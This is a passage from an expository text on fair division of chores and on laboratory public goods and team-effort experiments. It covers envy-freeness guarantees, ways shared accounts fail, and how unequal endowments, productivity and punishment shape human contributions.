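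The problem is harder when the chores differ from round to round. A common standard is envy-freeness up to one chore, which means that no agent would envy another if its own worst chore were left out. A single division can always meet this standard. In *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Elkind, Lam and colleagues (2024) show that two agents can meet it after every chore if they know all the chores in advance, even though they can't reassign work already done. Much like a running balance, their method gives each chore to an agent that doesn't envy the other. If both come to envy each other, it swaps the chores planned since the last point when neither did.

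Two agents do need this foresight. *Closing Gaps in Temporal Fair Division for Chores* (Teh, 2026) gives an example with three chores that cost one agent 3, 1 and 3 and the other 1, 3 and 3. If each agent takes the chore it finds harder among the first two, both still meet the standard, but giving the third chore to either agent breaks it. If they swap the first two, either can take the third and the standard still holds.

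With three or more agents, the standard can be impossible to meet even when all the chores are known in advance. Teh proves that this can happen with three agents and nine chores, and that no fixed relaxation of the standard can always be met. For two agents, he shows that meeting the standard at every step can multiply the total cost without limit, while an arbitrarily small relaxation may avoid the extra cost entirely.

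Chen (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division*, proves that a team of three or more can still keep each agent's burden, leaving out its most costly chore, at or below an equal share of the total so far at every step. Each agent judges this by its own costs, and the guarantee does not compare individual agents. If all agents agree on the costs, the running balance gives a stronger guarantee. It keeps any number of agents envy-free up to one chore without information about future chores.

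### How these arrangements fail

Disagreement about costs shows up when each agent keeps its own account. If A cooks and B cleans, and each finds that its own job costs 40 and the other's costs 20, each calculates that it has borne 10 more than half of the total. Both therefore believe that the other owes them, and their balances add up to +20, whereas balances in a shared account always add up to zero. Here the agents can fix the problem by swapping jobs. Each then thinks it has borne 10 less than half, and the balances add up to −20. If swapping doesn't help, the agents can alternate between jobs, which doesn't require them to agree on the costs.

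If an agent leaves in debt, nobody repays what it owes. In the four-agent rotation, D has paid nothing after three rounds. Its balance is −0.15, and A, B and C are each owed 0.05, which they lose if D leaves then. A debt that grows as an agent's departure approaches is the warning sign. Even an agent that stays may refuse the last turn if it knows the arrangement is about to end, because buying would leave it 0.12 worse off. A deposit of 0.12, returned after the agent's last turn, prevents this. A newcomer can also buy first, so that it starts in credit.

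If new members receive free scrip, agents can exploit the system by creating new identities, as they can in reputation systems. The accounts then list many members that have received help but given none.

Invented costs are hardest to detect when the team credits agents for whatever they say they spent. A buyer that claims 0.30 for one purchase may have been unlucky, since honest costs typically differ from the average of 0.20 by about 0.11. But over ten purchases, an honest buyer's average typically differs from 0.20 by only 0.034, so an average of 0.30 is very suspicious. The team can compare agents' average claims for similar jobs, or credit the same fixed amount to everyone, so that exaggeration gains nothing.

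## What people do in single and repeated team games

Economists have tested the predictions about self-interested agents on people since the late 1970s, mostly with linear public goods games. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players. The game is linear because every unit a player gives adds the same amount to the pool. The effort game works the same way, except that each agent's choice is all or nothing.

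### How contributions change over time

In a single round, self-interested players would give nothing. Around 1980, Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames found that people who played once typically gave 40 to 60 percent of their endowment. But when Isaac, McCue and Plott had people play repeatedly in 1985, contributions fell from round to round, and many later experiments found the same.

Reuben and Riedl report a typical case in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*. Groups of three stayed together for ten rounds. Each player had 20 points per round, and every point put in the pool returned half a point to each member, so the giver lost half a point and the other two gained half a point each. Players gave 31 percent of their points in the first five rounds and 11 percent in the last five. Self-interested players who knew the game would last ten rounds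 would have given nothing in any of them.

Meidinger, Rullière and Villeval (2000), in *Free-Riding and Fairness in Principal – Multi-Agent Relationships*, attribute this kind of decline mainly to a mixture of free-riders and conditional cooperators, who give as long as others do. Suppose two of three players start by giving 10 points and then match the average the other two gave in the previous round, while the third never gives anything. The first two then give 5 points each, then 2.5, then 1.25, although neither has become less willing to cooperate.

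In 1988, James Andreoni found that players whose groups were reshuffled after every round gave more than players in fixed groups, although only players in fixed groups can reward and punish each other. Some later comparisons found the same, and others found the opposite. The lack of a consistent advantage for fixed groups is less surprising if the players know which round is last, because a known end undermines the threat to stop giving.

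Contributions don't always decline. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues had pairs play online for at least 20 rounds, with a 50 percent chance of another round after each one from the 20th on. Equal partners gave 72 percent of their endowments on average, with no significant trend. Unlike the people in Reuben and Riedl's groups of three, these players had only one partner to watch, didn't know which round would be the last, and got back 0.8 of every unit they gave instead of 0.5. A trigger strategy would need a δ of at least 0.25 to sustain full contributions in these pairs, compared with 0.5 in the groups of three. Because the experiments differed in several ways, comparing them can't show which difference kept contributions high.

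### Short-term and continuing teams

*Incentive Contracts for Teams* (Landeo and Spier, 2015) reports a fairer test, run with 230 people at Harvard, that changed only whether the team continued. One participant, acting as employer, offered each of two agents 20 to 35 percent of the team's revenue and kept the rest. Each agent then chose whether to work, which cost 38. Revenue was 344 if both worked, 200 if one did and 100 if neither did. Short-term teams made this choice once. Continuing teams had a 75 percent chance of another round after each one, and the agents saw what their partner had done.

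An agent whose partner works adds 144 by working, so in a single round it needs a share of at least 38/144, or 26 percent, for working to be worthwhile. With a share of 20 or 25 percent, self-interested agents who meet once both shirk. With 30 or 35 percent, both working and both shirking are equilibria. Teams that play repeatedly can sustain work at any of the four shares.

In some sessions the agents could also tell each other whether they intended to work, but they didn't have to do what they said. The table shows how often both agents worked.

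| Share offered to each agent | Short-term, no messages | Continuing, no messages | Short-term, messages | Continuing, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 48% |
| 25% | 11% | 91% | 27% | 86% |
| 30% | 39% | 86% | 72% | 84% |
| 35% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| All offers | 33% | 79% | 55% | 74% |

Without messages, short-term teams behaved much as the theory predicts. When the share was too low to make working worthwhile, both agents shirked in 89 percent of cases. These agents were much less generous than the people who gave half their endowment in a single round, but they could choose only all or nothing. Landeo and Spier also counted only the last five of nine matches, when everyone had some experience.

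Continuing the relationship made the most difference at a share of 25 percent, where the rate of joint work rose from 11 to 91 percent. Employers' average payoff rose from 90 to 128, and the agents' combined payoff rose from 88 to 110. Messages helped short-term teams mainly at a share of 30 percent, where each agent wants to work if it expects the other to. Messages made no significant difference to continuing teams.

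The continuing teams that received 20 percent and couldn't send messages are the exception. Both agents would have been better off working, yet they never both worked. When a computer made the same offers to other pairs, both agents worked 76 percent of the time. Landeo and Spier conclude that agents were punishing employers for low offers. If both shirked, each agent lost only about 11 per round, while the employer lost 146. The result comes from only six offers, but agents who could send messages also both worked less often after a low offer from a person (48 percent) than after one from a computer (73 percent).

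Meidinger and colleagues found no such benefit from keeping teams together. Each team had a manager and two agents, one twice as productive as the other. The manager kept a quarter or half of the result, suggested an effort level, and normally divided the rest equally between the agents. If the result fell short, the manager could switch to paying the agents by productivity. All groups played 15 rounds, seven with reshuffled members and eight with fixed members.

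Both agents made at least the suggested effort in 21 percent of accepted contracts in the reshuffled groups and 16 percent in the fixed ones. The difference came from the generous contracts, in which the manager kept a quarter. These succeeded in 13 of 26 cases in the reshuffled groups but only 3 of 39 in the fixed groups. When the manager kept half, the fixed groups did somewhat better, succeeding in 14 of 69 contracts, compared with 8 of 75 in the reshuffled groups.

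In one fixed group, the manager and the less productive agent both tried for five rounds to establish a generous contract with high effort, but the more productive agent held back effort. The less productive agent then cut its own effort, and the manager responded with harsh offers, which that agent rejected. The two members most willing to cooperate ended up punishing each other because neither could punish the third alone. Threatening to pay by productivity did not help either, since the more productive agent stood to gain from it.

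These results are weak evidence that keeping a group together harms teamwork. The contracts come from only 15 groups, and decisions within a group influence one another. Cooperation is also measured against what the manager asked for, so a team that makes little effort counts as cooperating if the manager asked for little, while a hard-working team counts as failing if it falls just short of a high demand. Managers of fixed groups suggested the maximum effort in 38 percent of their generous contracts, twice as often as managers of reshuffled groups. The experiment does show that a long relationship isn't enough by itself to secure cooperation when the agents differ and the punishment falls on the wrong agent.

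### Unequal means and unequal productivity

Differences between agents also determine how much each has to give. Hauser and colleagues varied endowments and productivity in pairs of players. Endowments were either 50 each or 75 and 25. Productivity, the factor by which the experimenter multiplied a player's contribution, was either 1.6 each or 1.9 and 1.3. The pair then divided the pool equally.

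A trigger strategy sustains full contributions if, for each player,

δ ≥ (2 − own productivity) × own endowment / (partner's productivity × partner's endowment).

The numerator is twice what the player saves by giving nothing, and the denominator is twice what it then loses in each later round. A rich player saves more by giving nothing and loses less afterwards, because its partner has little to withhold.

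| Pair | Smallest δ for full contributions | Share of endowments contributed | Gain over endowments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both respects | 0.25 | 72% | 43% |
| Unequal productivity only | 0.37 | 73% | 44% |
| Richer player more productive | 0.23 | 74% | 55% |
| Unequal endowments only | 0.75 | 49% | 29% |
| Richer player less productive | None | 46% | 23% |

The pairs gave most where the required δ is low. If both players give everything, they always end up with the same payoff, so the richer one gains less. When only their endowments differ, each ends up with 80, a gain of 5 for the richer player and 55 for the poorer one. If the richer player is also less productive, each ends up with 72.5. This is less than the 75 the richer player started with, so no amount of patience makes full contributions worthwhile for that player.

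The pairs with the largest gain, 55 percent, cooperated about as much as pairs with unequal productivity only, giving almost the same share of their endowments. They produced more because the more productive player had more to contribute.

A firm that assigns budgets or working hours to a team can choose how unequally to divide them. In *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) use mathematics and simulations to compare the division of endowments that sustains full contributions at the lowest δ with the one that produces the largest total. Both give more to the more productive players, but the division that produces the largest total is always more unequal.

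With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the first division gives the more productive player 69 percent of the endowments. Full contributions are then an equilibrium down to a δ of 0.17 and yield a gain of 71 percent. If δ is 0.5, the second division gives that player 87 percent and raises the gain to 82 percent, but full contributions stop being an equilibrium if δ falls even slightly. Hauser and colleagues gave the more productive player 75 percent, which lies between the two.

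In Hübner and colleagues' simulations, the best division was also a compromise, closer to the first when cooperation was difficult. In one example with three players, the least productive player was given nothing to contribute. For larger groups with the same productivities, the division that works at the lowest δ approaches equality.

### When the team has to reach a target

The advantage of giving more to productive players may depend on the kind of job. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, compared linear games with threshold games, in which the team gets a fixed reward if it reaches a target and nothing otherwise. Their data cover 16 versions of the games and 1,692 students in Beijing. In the ten two-player versions, each student played about 20 rounds with one partner and then about 20 more with a new partner in the opposite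 role.

The two-player linear games used Hauser and colleagues' design, with endowments of 24 each or 36 and 12, and the results were similar. Pairs contributed about 70 percent of their endowments when the players were equal, when they differed only in productivity, or when the richer player was also more productive. They contributed significantly less when the players differed only in endowment, and least, about 55 percent, when the richer player was less productive.

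Both players gave everything in 43.5 percent of rounds when the richer player was more productive, in 26.1 percent when they differed only in endowments, and in 18.3 percent when the richer player was less productive. As before, pairs whose richer player was also more productive gained most.

In the threshold games, each player received 20 if the pair reached the target. If the pair fell short, the players lost whatever they had given, unlike the streetlight contributors who get their money back if the project fails. Wang and colleagues set each target so that the pair would reach it exactly if both players gave half their endowment. The table shows this solution and the cheapest one. It lists the richer player first, or the more productive player if both are equally rich.

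| Pair | Endowments | Productivity | Target | Half each | Cheapest way to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both respects | 24, 24 | 1, 1 | 24 | 12 + 12 | Any contributions that add up to 24 |
| Unequal endowments only | 36, 12 | 1, 1 | 24 | 18 + 6 | Any contributions that add up to 24 |
| Unequal productivity only | 24, 24 | 3, 1 | 48 | 12 + 12 | 16 + 0 |
| Richer player more productive | 36, 12 | 3, 1 | 60 | 18 + 6 | 20 + 0 |
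| Richer player less productive | 36, 12 | 1, 3 | 36 | 18 + 6 | 0 + 12 |

Here, pairs with unequal endowments reached the target less often and gained less than equal pairs or pairs that differed only in productivity. This was true of all three kinds of pairs with unequal endowments, including those in which the richer player was more productive. These pairs failed most in the first few rounds, when many players gave too little and others gave more than they needed to.

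The players had to agree on how much each would give, which is harder when their endowments are unequal. Suppose two equally productive players have 36 and 12. If they give the same proportion, 18 and 6, they end up with 38 and 26. If they give the same amount, 12 each, they end up with 44 and 20. Both splits are equilibria of a single round. The richer player prefers equal amounts and the poorer player prefers equal proportions. If each acts on their own preference, they give 12 and 6 and miss the target.

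In the linear game, a player who gives more encourages the other to do the same. Wang and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between a player's contribution and the partner's in the previous round. In the threshold game, the relationship was weak or negative, since a partner who gives more than necessary leaves less for the other to contribute.

Groups of four showed the same contrast between the two games as pairs did. When the richer players were more productive, groups gained more than any others in the linear game but less than equal groups in the threshold game. Pairs learned to coordinate better after a few rounds, but the success rate in groups of four stayed low throughout.

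The threshold and linear games differ in the players' productivity gap and the number of rounds, as well as in the shape of the reward. One player was three times as productive as the other in the unequal threshold games, but only about one and a half times as productive in the unequal linear games. The two-player linear games ended at random after 20 to 25 rounds, while the threshold games always lasted 20. Wang and colleagues therefore analyse the two games separately. Within each game, they treat every pair as an independent observation although each student was in two pairs, which may make the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

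### Equal amounts or equal proportions

Richer players usually gave more than poorer ones, but a smaller share of what they had. When players in Hauser and colleagues' games differed only in their endowments, the richer ones gave 47 percent of their 75, or about 35, and the poorer ones gave 54 percent of their 25, or about 14. When the richer player was also less productive, the richer players gave 40 percent and the poorer ones 63 percent. In 12 percent of those rounds, both players gave 25, which was everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had.

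The gap almost disappeared when the richer player was more productive. In that case, Hauser and colleagues' players gave 73 and 74 percent. In Wang and colleagues' threshold game, richer and more productive players gave a larger proportion of their money, partly because some of them reached the target alone. A player who does this gives 20 and receives 20, and so gains nothing, while the partner gains 20.

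Most people seem to think that proportional giving is fairer. In *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023) asked 558 students, who had all played both roles in a threshold game, what each player should have given. The most common answer by far was the same proportion of each endowment. But when endowments were unequal, only about a quarter of the pairs settled on proportional contributions. Others gave equal amounts, something in between, or nothing. The 2026 results reuse the data from three of the five versions of this game, so these findings aren't independent support for them.

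To see what might lie behind the choices, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated players who respond to their partner's last contribution and slowly adopt rules that bring them more utility. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the contributions and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the endowments, a player's utility is

payoff − β × |*c*₁ − *c*₂| / larger endowment − γ × |*c*₁/*e*₁ − *c*₂/*e*₂|.

β measures how much players dislike giving different amounts, and γ measures how much they dislike giving different proportions. A β of 0 and a γ of 14 fit the linear games best. With these values, if one player gives everything and the other gives half, each behaves as if it had lost 7 points. Many combinations fit the threshold games about equally well, but in all of them both β and γ were above 0. This is consistent with players who disagree about what equal giving means.

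A good fit doesn't show that people have these preferences. Self-interested players in a lasting pair also match their partner's contributions, because they benefit when the partner keeps giving. Strategic matching can't be told apart from a wish to be fair without a one-shot version of the linear game. A dislike of unequal contributions doesn't seem to explain the students' behavior on its own, since simulated players with this dislike but no ability to respond to their partner gave much less than the students did.

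Rounds in which both players give everything are also hard to interpret. The players give equal proportions, receive equal payoffs and produce the largest possible total, so they could have been aiming for any of these.

### Which norms people enforce

People show which rule they care about when they pay to punish someone for breaking it. In some of Reuben and Riedl's groups, any member who had seen the contributions could spend a point to take three points from another. Self-interested players would never do this in a game with a known end, because punishing costs money and nobody expects it to change later behaviour. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had already shown in 2002 that people punish free-riders even if they will never meet them again.

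In some groups, one member had an advantage, either 40 points instead of 20 or a return from the pool of 0.75 per point instead of 0.5. Some of the richer members could give all 40 points, while others could give at most 20, like everyone else. The table shows the average contributions in points.

| Group | Advantaged member, no punishment | Each other member, no punishment | Advantaged member, punishment | Each other member, punishment |
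|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | – | 4.2 | – | 16.2 |
| One member richer, can give up to 20 | 9.4 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| One member richer, can give up to 40 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 28.3 | 15.4 |
| One member with a higher return | 9.9 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 12.2 |

Without punishment, giving declined in every kind of group. With punishment, 17 of the 43 groups had at least five rounds in which everyone gave the maximum. Those 17 groups don't reveal which fairness rule they followed, so Reuben and Riedl examined the other 26 and estimated how much members had to give to avoid being punished by one another.

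When the richer member could give up to 40, the others punished that member for giving less than about 2.2 times as much as they did. The richer member punished the others for giving less than about 0.56 times what the richer member gave, so both sides enforced roughly the same rule, that contributions should be proportional to endowments. When the richer member could give only 20, both sides enforced equal contributions, although this left the richer member with almost twice the earnings of the others. The richer member could still have given more than the others, because average contributions in these groups were not close to the limit. The cap seems to have changed what people considered a fair share, even though it didn't change the difference in wealth.

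The members agreed less about how much each should give when one of them got a higher return. The others punished that member for giving less than about twice what they gave, the amount that would have made everyone's earnings equal. The member with the higher return punished the others for giving less than an equal amount. Each side enforced the rule that favored it, although the disagreement is much less clear when the estimate includes the groups that reached full contributions.

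People with no stake were also divided. Reuben and Riedl asked 225 students what two members should give if the third gives less than the maximum. For groups of equals, 74 percent of the answers were equal amounts. For groups with a richer member who could give up to 40, the most common rule was contributions in proportion to endowments, with 36 percent of the answers, while equal earnings accounted for 26 percent. When one member had a higher return, no rule accounted for more than 29 percent.

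Punishment kept contributions high, but it also destroyed money. Over the ten rounds, groups that could punish didn't earn significantly more than groups that couldn't. But earnings were rising in the groups that could punish and falling in the others, so a team that stays together longer has more to gain from punishment.
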